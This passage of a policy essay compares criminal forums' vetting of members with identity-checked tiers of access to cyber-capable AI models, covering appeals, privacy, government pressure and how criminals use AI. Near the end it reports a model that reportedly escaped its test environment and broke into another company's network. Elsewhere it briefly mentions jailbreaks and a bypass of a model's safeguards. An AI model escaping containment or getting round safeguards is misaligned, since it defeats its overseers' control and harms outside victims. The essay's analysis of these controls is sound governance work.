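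People can lose access without doing anything malicious. An individual who turns off the extra account security, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, may lose approval and have to verify their identity and apply again. If someone fails the identity check, support staff can't overrule the result or explain which checks led to it. This secrecy makes it harder for an impostor to learn how to pass, but it also prevents an honest applicant from finding out why they failed.

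The process has failed at least once. OpenAI says it fixed a technical issue in verification, removed Blue access from the people affected and invited them to apply again under the current rules. It apologised and said the error was its own. Some of these people had probably got in without a complete check, since OpenAI made them verify again, but it does not say how many accounts were involved.

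### What OpenAI can see

After approving a user, a company can catch misuse only if it can see what the user does. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the AI company does not store their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention for its more permissive models, especially when customers used them through another company's platform and OpenAI could see less about who was asking and why. Daybreak approval currently neither grants nor removes zero data retention, but an organisation that has it must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

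Monitoring also lets OpenAI move users to what is in effect a tier below the public one. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, and the model then refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. Whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, OpenAI also monitors it for misbehavior by the model itself.

Daybreak users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Security companies can join a partner programme that lets them use the model on a client's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, PwC, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among the members. The partner agrees with the client on what to test and does not hand over access to the model. OpenAI therefore relies on its partners to know their own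 clients, much as a forum relies on members to know the newcomers they sponsor.

### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic also asks some users outside its security programme for identification. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said when it introduced the checks that users might be prompted when they tried to use certain capabilities or during routine platform checks. Users show an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, student cards or digital driving licences. Persona holds the document and selfie outside Anthropic's own systems.

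This is enough to link an account to a person, but a passport doesn't show that its owner tests software for a living. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a separate scheme in which the company asks for evidence of that work. The scheme had one level until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three. All three include recent Mythos models, so an individual researcher with a passport and a paid plan can now apply to use successors of the model that only organisations chosen for Glasswing could use in April.

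The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including people who look for flaws for rewards. They verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and it covers writing exploits and offensive tools. Up to 75 people in an organisation can use it. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other, and is limited to 25 people per organisation. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, it loses access everywhere on the platform until it is back within the limit.

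Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and anything that causes physical damage. It can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What a testing firm has to prove

A firm that tests other companies' networks can qualify for Red Team Access with a single strong credential in its own name, such as accreditation from a recognised body like CREST or a recent entry in the public catalogue of software flaws that credits the firm with the discovery.

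A small firm that has neither must have been a registered business for at least a year and have public information about its services. At least two of its testers need certificates in offensive security, and the firm must supply a recent test report, contract or client reference with the confidential parts removed. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

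The firm must also self-certify that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its staff use and has protected its accounts against phishing. Anthropic aims to finish its review in two weeks but says that high demand is causing delays. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets that while it waits.

The firm's first approval covers only its own systems and independent research, so it still can't use Claude's extra abilities for its clients. To do that, it must apply again for each service, and clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let customers give the model instructions themselves. The firm can be removed from the programme for serving customers without approval.

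These requirements are fairly good evidence that the firm exists and does the work it describes. A criminal could register a company, but would have to wait a year, recruit qualified testers and produce a plausible record of past work. The requirements are weaker evidence of the firm's intentions, because credit for discovering a flaw mostly shows skill, which Darkode's members also wanted to see in an applicant.

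Applicants who fail can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic encourages them to do so if they have stronger evidence. This is fair to a real firm that sent the wrong document, but it also gives an impostor a chance to make a false story more convincing.

Anthropic generally requires people in the programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for their internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

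### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its programme in September 2026, starting with organisations whose failure would hurt many other people. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. The programme had more than 650 partners at launch.

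They received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws, and CodeMender, a tool that helps automate the repairs. Any Google Cloud customer could use CodeMender with publicly available models, so only the specialised model was restricted. Shao reports that Google has since begun offering vetted defenders its much more powerful Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations". This comes closer to judging character than an identity check does, though Google does not explain what would count against an applicant. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or sell it.

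| Programme and tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity or organisation check; hardware key for individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned use | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; GPT-5.6-Cyber |
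| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red access | Separate approval and a required security setup | OpenAI's most advanced security model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Adults and organisations | Identity or business check; description of the work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing work; declared background checks and security controls | Authorised break-in tests; exploit development |
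| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Google Fairwind | Governments and organisations | Background check on the organisation | Gemini models for security work, some without cyber guardrails |

### A head start for defenders

The companies do not expect to keep these abilities from criminals forever. OpenAI predicted in February that many capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run without supervision. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before attackers have the same tools. Flynn makes a similar argument for Fairwind.

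This is a more modest aim than preventing misuse, and an easier one to achieve. Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to find and repair the worst flaws in its software. If the checks keep a new model from criminals for 90 days, the hospital has enough time, even if every criminal can use something equally good on day 91. If repairs take 120 days, the hospital is exposed for a month. The value of a tier therefore depends on how quickly approved users repair things as well as on how few impostors get in. Slow approval reduces that value because it leaves users less time to make repairs before criminals get an equally good model.

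The argument works best for software flaws, because repairing them can remove the danger. It works less well for weaknesses that defenders can't fix quickly, such as people's lack of immunity to a dangerous virus.

### The government's part in deciding

Anthropic reviews every organisation that applies for Specialized Access, its top tier, "in collaboration with the US government". The applicant has to show that it is authorised to test systems of this kind and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. The term "collaboration" leaves it unclear whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

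It is understandable to involve officials, who may know about threats to a power grid, or about an applicant's connections, that a private company cannot lawfully discover. But access for an organisation outside the United States then depends partly on a foreign government's opinion of it. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, both in the US and abroad. Glasswing members, which Anthropic picked in the spring, moved into this tier without needing fresh approval for current models, so they kept their advantage.

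Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates, including the risk of the applicant being forced to share its access. An honest company could therefore be refused because of where it is based. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might use the capabilities for other purposes.

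Governments are also among the most favoured customers. Google gave them priority for Fairwind, OpenAI has a separate application route for them, and Anthropic lists the evidence a government red team should supply.

### Earlier proposals

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI first attracted attention as a way to find people building dangerous models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run these checks. Customers who used more than a certain amount would have to identify themselves, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. A cloud company can cut off a customer's computing power at any time, which a chip seller can't easily do after a sale.

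A threshold of this kind misses people who only use a finished model, because asking it a few hundred questions takes very little computing power compared with training it. In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed to address this by checking the identities and past queries of the model's users, instead of checking the cloud company's customers.

Wybitul's scheme, also from 2025, divides access more finely than any current programme. It sorts the model's answers into risk categories and sets a required credential for each. The system releases an answer only if the user's verified credentials meet the requirement.

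### One request through Wybitul's scheme

A university virologist who works on vaccines might want to ask Wybitul's example question about a virus's surface proteins. The virologist first supplies an identity document, proof of employment and a biosafety certificate. Someone has to confirm with the university and the certificate's issuer that these are real, and the provider then records the credentials on the account.

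The virologist types the question, and a classifier assigns the model's answer to a category such as advanced virology. Wybitul suggests building this classifier into the model, because a smaller, separate program might not be able to interpret what a more capable model has written. The system looks up what the category requires, finds the biosafety certificate on the account and releases the answer. A student who had passed only the identity check would be refused.

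Classifying the answer works better than classifying the question when a user disguises a dangerous question as part of a novel, because a useful reply would still contain dangerous information that the classifier can recognise. It helps less when a user splits a task into harmless-looking pieces, which the provider could catch only by looking at the account's whole history.

The scheme also needs somebody to define the categories. A category such as "advanced virology" could be so broad that it stops a student from studying for an exam, or so narrow that it misses the dangerous parts. A provider would have to revise the list as models gained new abilities, and find a trustworthy certificate issuer in every country where it had customers. Today's programmes avoid much of this by giving each account a tier and relaxing the safeguards for a broad kind of work.

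Both approaches leave out whether the target has agreed to be tested. Suppose a penetration tester asks for a working exploit for a flaw in a client's server. Wybitul's scheme could require a professional certificate, and Anthropic could require Red Team Access and approval for client work. A tester who has all of these could still use the exploit against a company that never agreed to a test.

Here, the client's permission makes a request lawful rather than criminal. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is a general promise made when they apply. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should stop it from entering the wrong network by accident, but it relies on the researcher to identify the right network honestly. A provider could get closer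 to checking the purpose by asking for a signed authorisation that names the systems and the dates, then confirming it with the systems' owner. That would take far more work than checking a passport once, and a tester with a new client every week would need a new check every week.

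## Differences between criminal forums and lawful AI providers

An AI company that gives people attack tools has to ask whether the owner of the target network has agreed to the attack, which a criminal forum has no reason to do. This affects how much the company can learn from the forums. The company has better vetting tools than a forum administrator, which makes the forums a stronger precedent, but it uses them to check for the owner's consent, which forums hardly attempt.

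### Who pays when vetting fails

When a forum admits a ripper, its own members lose money. They complain there, and they leave if it happens often enough, so the administrator hears about the mistake and bears part of the harm. When an AI company approves a criminal, the victim may be a hospital that has never been its customer. The company may never hear of the attack, and the hospital may not find out which model the attacker used.

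As a made-up example, suppose a customer brings in $2,400 a year, and a criminal who gets approval does $1 million of damage. Only $20,000 of this falls on the company, in legal fees and lost business. A company that counts only its own costs gains by approving anyone whose chance of being a criminal is below 12%. If it had to pay for all the damage, the limit would be 0.24%. (A fair limit would be somewhat higher, because honest customers get benefits that the $2,400 doesn't capture.)

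This weakens the precedent quite a lot, because forum administrators have a reason to vet well even if they care only about themselves, while an AI company needs another motive, such as regulation, fear of a scandal or the conscience of its staff. These motives can be strong. XSS banned ransomware advertising when harm to outsiders brought the forum unwelcome publicity, and an AI company may react the same way.

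Forum vetting most resembles an AI company's task when the aim is to keep out police, because an undercover officer hides their purpose, just as a criminal applying for access to a security model does. This precedent is rather discouraging, since an FBI agent still became an administrator of DarkMarket.

### Checking buyers

Forums mainly vet sellers because a buyer who pays in advance can't easily cheat anyone. An AI company can also take payment in advance, but it still has to worry about what the buyer will do with the model.

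Successful forums in the 23-forum study were no more likely than the others to verify ordinary users, and were less likely to sell them a privileged status. Among forums where the answer was known, Campobasso and colleagues found paid status for ordinary users on three of seven successful forums and eight of 13 others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, so the gap means little by itself. But it fits their impression that the two groups made money in different ways. Unsuccessful forums tended to sell subscriptions with cosmetic perks, and their administrators often sold their own products. Successful forums relied more on fees from sellers.

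Forums therefore provide almost no evidence about whether checking customers' intentions works, which weakens the precedent. Forums had little reason to try such checks, so the lack of evidence doesn't count against the checks. Some entry checks, such as Darkode's introductions, applied to buyers as well as sellers. But Darkode's members wanted to make sure that a newcomer was a real criminal, while an AI company wants to make sure that a customer isn't one.

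### What an AI company can do that a forum cannot

If checks are somewhat useful to forum administrators, they should be more useful to an AI company, because only the company can call the police. The company loses some of this advantage because it serves so many strangers.

| | Criminal forum | AI company | Effect on the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A nickname and its record | A legal name, and for firms a registration | Strengthens |
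| Observation | Posts and members' complaints | Prompts and answers, if the company keeps them | Strengthens |
| Stopping misuse | A ban, usually after someone has lost money | Blocking a request or closing an account during a task | Strengthens |
| Punishment | A lost deposit or a ruined nickname | Lost access, a lawsuit or a report to the police | Strengthens, where courts can reach the person |
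| References | Members who know the newcomer | An employer or certifying body, or nobody | Weakens |
| Numbers | Usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of members | Up to hundreds of millions of users | Weakens |

The most useful of these powers is probably the ability to step in during a task. A vendor can't take back a copy of malware after selling it, but OpenAI can block or slow a request, or pass it to a fallback model, before the answer is complete. It sometimes does this even to approved customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists other powers that a company keeps as long as it hosts the model itself, including limiting each account's usage, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model altogether. But the company can't recall an exploit that a customer has already saved.

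A company can spot a pattern of misuse only if it keeps records. Anthropic required customers of its model Fable 5 to let it store their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Even 30 days may not be enough. If a company deletes everything after 30 days and an attacker spreads a task evenly over 90, the company never has records of more than a third of the task at once.

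Legal threats work only on people the courts can reach. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and may even take direction from the government there. A company that learns such a person's real name can do little except refuse to serve them again. This is still better than a forum's ban, which a user can evade by choosing a new nickname, because a new passport is harder to get.

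Forum vendors behave well largely because they want to keep trading under the same name. But a customer who wants a single exploit loses very little when the AI provider closes the account afterwards, so the provider has to catch the misuse in progress or rely on the law.

A forum can often ask its members about a newcomer, but an AI company seldom has anyone to ask. The closest thing to vouching that Wybitul suggests is having an authorised representative of an institution confirm that the user belongs to it. This representative would confirm only an affiliation and would risk much less than a forum sponsor, who may have to repay a newcomer's victims. A researcher who works alone has no such representative.

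AI providers can have far more users than criminal forums, which makes it harder to judge each applicant carefully. The median successful forum had about 85,000 members and the median of the others about 311,000, based on figures from Campobasso and colleagues. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Most of them will never apply for a restricted tier, but if 100,000 did and each application took an hour to review, the company would need about 55 people working full time for a year. Darkode's members could discuss applications one by one, but an AI company is likely to automate most of its checks, and software can verify a passport more easily than it can judge what an applicant plans to do with the model.

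### The seller as gatekeeper

AI companies have no equivalent to the neutral mediators on the more successful forums, because the company that sells access also writes the rules and decides who qualifies. It resembles a forum administrator who also trades on the forum, which makes the forums' vetting a weaker precedent for identity-checked access.

A forum administrator who also trades there gains by keeping rivals out. An AI company mostly gains by accepting applicants as customers, though some may be rivals, such as a start-up whose security product competes with its own. A forum's mediator settles disputes between two other people, whereas an AI company is a party to the dispute when an applicant challenges a refusal.

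When Anthropic and OpenAI could decide for themselves who got access to their most powerful models, they often included major enterprise customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The companies may have been favouring their best customers, or they may have been trying to protect the most widely used software first. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the applications the companies turned down.

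Small applicants probably suffer more from this conflict than large ones gain. A $1 million contract easily pays for a week of careful review, but a $200-a-month subscription does not cover a day of an employee's time to find out why the subscriber failed an automated check. Even an honest company can therefore treat the two applicants very differently.

### Outside reviewers and published criteria

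Toh and Jain consider who should sort AI systems into access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independent checks their decisions. Legislators have more authority but are slow and can set only coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, which would publish the criteria for each tier, the evidence it requires and the conditions of access. Their model for international coordination is the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The proposal is sensible, but they don't test whether independent bodies could keep up with the pace of model releases.

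Instead of approving every applicant, an outside body could audit a random sample of a company's approvals afterwards, so applicants would face no extra delay. If 5% of the approvals were mistakes, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The auditors would still have to recognise the mistakes, and they would need an income that didn't depend on pleasing the company.

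Publishing the criteria is an easier remedy. Wybitul wants companies to do this so that users can obtain the right credentials in advance, and to tell users they refuse which credential is missing. Impostors can read the criteria too, but how much this helps them depends on the evidence required. Someone who learns that a programme requires a certificate in offensive security still has to pass the exam. Secrecy is more useful for criteria that are easy to get around, such as a rule that flags accounts less than a week old.

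### The political risk of government lists

Events in the United States in 2026 suggest that a government may not be a better judge than the providers of who should have the models, even though it doesn't sell them.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order from early June that set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to preview certain models before any other "trusted partner" gets them. The threshold for which models count is classified.

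On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everybody.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that the flaws uncovered by this bypass were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic was defending its own product, but by its account the government had offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging either side.

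The order also hurt the people tiered access is supposed to help. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the security and technology industries. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide about two and a half weeks later. Lutnick said the government had been working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). A group of US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under separate government approval.

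If Anthropic had had a passport on file for every customer, it could have cut off only its foreign customers, and its American customers would have had much less reason to complain. Records that a company collects to find criminals can therefore make it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality.

In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. An official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true if officials influence the choice informally, but then an applicant has no formal decision to challenge. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership of the trusted partner programme as highly sought after, though its rules were unclear to people outside the administration.

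The administration has been equally secretive about how it tests models. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted it released. Large companies had read it, but open-source developers were mostly left out, and small developers who haven't seen the framework can't prepare for its tests.

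RUSI worries about capture, meaning governments shaping what AI companies offer. Without a shared standard, each company has to negotiate alone. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse anything because the government had designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government in a dispute with a company can hardly be neutral when deciding who may use the company's products.

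RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out officials' powers to demand information about a model and to evaluate it. These powers cover officials' own access, not which customers should qualify. But a government could make the rules for a customer list public too, with published criteria and a way to contest a refusal. Anthropic has asked for a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and a similar process would make sense for blocking customers.

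### Refusals and appeals

Several people have described their refusals on OpenAI's public support forum. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes applying to OpenAI's programme as an individual, for private research. The identity-checking firm Persona accepted the researcher's documents, but OpenAI's page displayed a message that it couldn't verify the researcher's identity or that the account was ineligible. Anthropic's programme had approved the researcher immediately.

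The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by mistakenly applying as an organisation first. A colleague on the same team had passed after several tries on different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that the process "does not support retries or appeals". After a further complaint, they moved the discussion to a private support ticket.

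In another case, according to *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been in the programme for more than a month lost access because of the technical fault for which OpenAI later apologised. When the user verified again, as asked, OpenAI found them ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval and called the new outcome a "definitive eligibility result".

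OpenAI's ordinary identity checks have caused similar trouble. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer describes going through the check to use GPT-5 in a program. The system confirmed that the check had succeeded, then showed the developer's identity as rejected and offered no second attempt.

These are one-sided accounts from people with a grievance, and they don't show how often mistakes happen. OpenAI may also have had reasons it didn't want to reveal. Still, its replies confirm that the applicants got no explanation or review. A trader accused of cheating on Darkode could at least read the accusation and answer it.

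OpenAI has since softened its position slightly and now says that an applicant may submit verification again if the page offers another attempt. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* promises users several attempts, then a form for asking staff to look into a failure. When reviewing an appeal, staff can open the record held by Persona. People who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can fill in a separate form.

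Letting applicants try again admits more impostors as well as more honest people. Suppose an honest applicant passes 90% of the time, an impostor passes 10% of the time, and attempts are independent. With three attempts, the honest applicant's chance of passing rises to 99.9% and the impostor's to 27%. Allowing retries makes sense if honest applicants greatly outnumber impostors and an impostor can't do much damage, but not for access to the most dangerous capabilities.

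Retrying also doesn't help when the same fault recurs each time, as seems to have happened to the security researcher. Having an employee examine such a case is more useful, and it helps an impostor less than unlimited retries would.

### Privacy and stolen documents

Anthropic's identity checks upset some users as soon as they appeared in its privacy policy. Gizmodo reports that some critics saw them as the start of an internet where people must prove their identity to a large technology company before using a service. The choice of Persona, which had been in a controversy earlier in the year, also worried them. Anthropic says that it uses the documents only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, does not train models on them, and discloses them to outsiders only when the law requires it.

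A promise about how identity data will be used doesn't protect users if the data is stolen. In September 2026 Nexus, a criminal marketplace tied to Russia, was selling access to what it said were 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the identity-checking firm IDScan then confirmed a breach. IDScan put a notice on its website but told search engines not to list the page.

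Whittaker (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that IDScan's own preliminary estimate was much lower, at 13 to 15 million people. The hackers had access to its systems for at least five months, from April to September. IDScan is a separate company from Persona and checks the customers of businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. But the breach shows that collections of identity documents attract criminals and that a theft can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic and OpenAI both use Persona, so a breach there could expose customers of both.

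Forum members run less of this risk because forums seldom ask for their legal names. Darkode's leaked database contained mostly nicknames and conversations. Criminals' willingness to be vetted is therefore weak evidence that lawful users will accept an identity check. Forums ask members to prove their skill and reliability, whereas an AI company asks for an identity document, which is what criminals try hardest to keep private.

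### Researchers and foreigners left out

Some honest people are willing to be checked but can't pass. Anthropic accepts physical identity documents from most countries but rejects expired and temporary paper ones, so a researcher waiting for a new passport may have no acceptable document. Independent researchers who use OpenAI's programme also have to look after a hardware key. OpenAI warns that users who lose every way of signing in and every recovery key may lose their account permanently.

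Foreigners face further obstacles. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and territories for its general identity checks. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asks whether holding a Russian passport disqualifies someone who lives elsewhere. Someone replying in the same thread complains that Persona gives very little information about which countries it supports. A company may have good legal reasons to exclude a country, but a blanket rule also excludes people who have left that country.

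The same problem arises outside computer security. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to selected "trusted" users. In *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), the Pakistani advocacy group Digital Rights Foundation objects to private companies controlling access to such tools, citing concerns about accountability and fairness, but it doesn't document a specific case of OpenAI turning a scientist away.

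Forums exclude capable people too, such as a skilled programmer who knows none of the members, but the loss falls mainly on the programmer and the forum. When an AI company refuses a genuine security researcher, a flaw may go unfixed in software that thousands of other people use. Wrongful refusals, like wrongful approvals, can harm outsiders, and a company that considers only its own losses will take too little care to avoid either.

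## What criminals seek from AI and where else they can get it

Refusing a criminal access to an AI model prevents harm only if the model would have helped them and they can't get similar help elsewhere. There is now some evidence on both points, much of it from criminal forums, where members discuss the AI tools they use, sell and complain about.

### Talk about AI on criminal forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines whether AI is changing cybercrime. Its title refers to two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person could use software to do the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", chatbots help criminals write code, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

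They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI model write a program from a plain description). The search found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. A program grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions. An update added data up to 10 July 2026.

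The total overstates criminal interest in AI because the search terms also included common words such as "model" and "prompt". Hughes and colleagues used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking, and it excluded 97% of the total as unrelated. None of the 11 AI-related topics they tracked ever had more than 100 threads in a month.

Members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that vendors advertise as having no safeguards and, often, extra training in crime. They speculated about it at length and often asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these tools to learn hacking or write working malware. Many reviewers said the tools were not very useful, and some said the tools couldn't produce usable code without an expert's guidance.

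Mainstream chatbots helped more, but they mostly helped people who could already program and so could spot mistakes. Beginners needed them less than one might expect, because forums already offer plenty of ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw.

### What members do use AI for

Forum members mainly used AI for fraud and easy-money schemes. They used it to fill websites with text that would earn advertising revenue, produce e-books, and write messages for romance scams. Many of these schemes earn very little per page or victim, so they are profitable only on a large scale.

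From January 2026, many forum members used Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. They mostly wanted ordinary code for illegal businesses. A fraudulent shop needs much the same website as an honest one, so restricting only a model's most dangerous abilities would hardly affect this demand.

Safeguards such as refusals and blocking did seem to add friction for ordinary users. After late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards, were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days. One paid service made fake nude images of real people for $1 each or $8 for ten. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, since a rising price could mean that safeguards were making the images harder to produce. This evidence doesn't show what an identity check would add.

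The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking elsewhere, tools and tutorials would have appeared on these forums too. That is reasonable for techniques that people can profitably sell, but less so for the best ones, because a gang that could reliably break into companies with AI might well keep its method secret. Herley and Florêncio made the same point about stolen card numbers, which thieves had little reason to sell cheaply to strangers.

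### Evidence of more capable attackers

The reports of more advanced use in 2026 mostly describe a different kind of offender. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that AI has moved from assisting hackers to carrying out attacks by itself. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber security services, supports this with three cases:

- an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, conducted almost entirely by AI
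- a model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's network
- attacks on several government organisations in an Asian country by August 2026, reportedly by suspected Chinese state actors using autonomous tools

Two of these involve espionage or suspected state actors, and in the other the attacker was the model itself. None involves the sort of person who asks for a free chatbot on a forum. The espionage may also have been less novel than it sounds. Hughes and colleagues discuss an Anthropic report on AI-assisted espionage and note that the groups used AI to run existing tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that the attempts often failed.

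Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, is more concerned with opportunistic criminals, who attack whatever is easiest. They use AI to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of some attacks. Sanabria had seen little evidence that they commonly use it to find new flaws, and guesses this is because they still earn enough from flaws that have been public for years. But if AI became good enough to carry out whole attacks, Sanabria would expect criminals to adopt it quickly.

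In October 2026 so many critical software flaws were disclosed that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats this as the point when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. But disclosures are weak evidence of crime, because defenders also look for flaws and publish them. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that even an accidental public release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends more than it transformed the risk. After Black October, Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it".

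The forum data end in July, before most of this happened and only about three months after Mythos Preview appeared. Few criminals are likely to have had access to the model. Forum members may have shown little interest in advanced hacking with AI partly because the models they could get weren't good enough.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. They gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out what each fix repaired and built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. It did this for six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

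A criminal would still have to bring victims to the page and make money from their files. But forum members who advertise for full-time developers can easily afford $1,000, so the low demand for advanced capabilities on forums may not last.

### Services sold as criminal AI

People refused by an AI company might turn to services advertised for criminal use. These services appear to contain much less original technology than their vendors imply. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 services selling access to jailbroken models relied on only eight underlying services.

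When people who said they had developed one much-publicised criminal chatbot withdrew it, they admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions, and that anybody could get similar or better results from ChatGPT itself or from the old, freely available model they had used. They blamed the media for making it sound dangerous. Security companies had also helped publicise such tools, and they have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat.

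A service that secretly passes its customers' questions to a mainstream model is a poor way around tiered access. Its customers can get only the answers available to the account behind the service, and they lose access if the AI company closes that account. A service that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on such an account, but its customers could also get the model elsewhere.

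Buyers also face the problem Akerlof described. They can't easily tell which model a service uses, or whether it is better than a free one, until they pay. This may help explain why so many forum members asked for free access.

### Resold and fraudulent accounts

Forum members also buy accounts on mainstream AI platforms. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in them, along with requests for help getting around bans. Much of the demand came from members who kept reaching their usage limits and wanted premium accounts for less than the official price. Scams also increased notably in 2026, with vendors taking money for access to Claude that they did not have.

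Hughes and colleagues describe a trade in ordinary subscriptions. A buyer who wanted the abilities of a restricted tier would need an account that had already passed the identity check, and its owner would have more to lose by selling it than the owner of an ordinary subscription.

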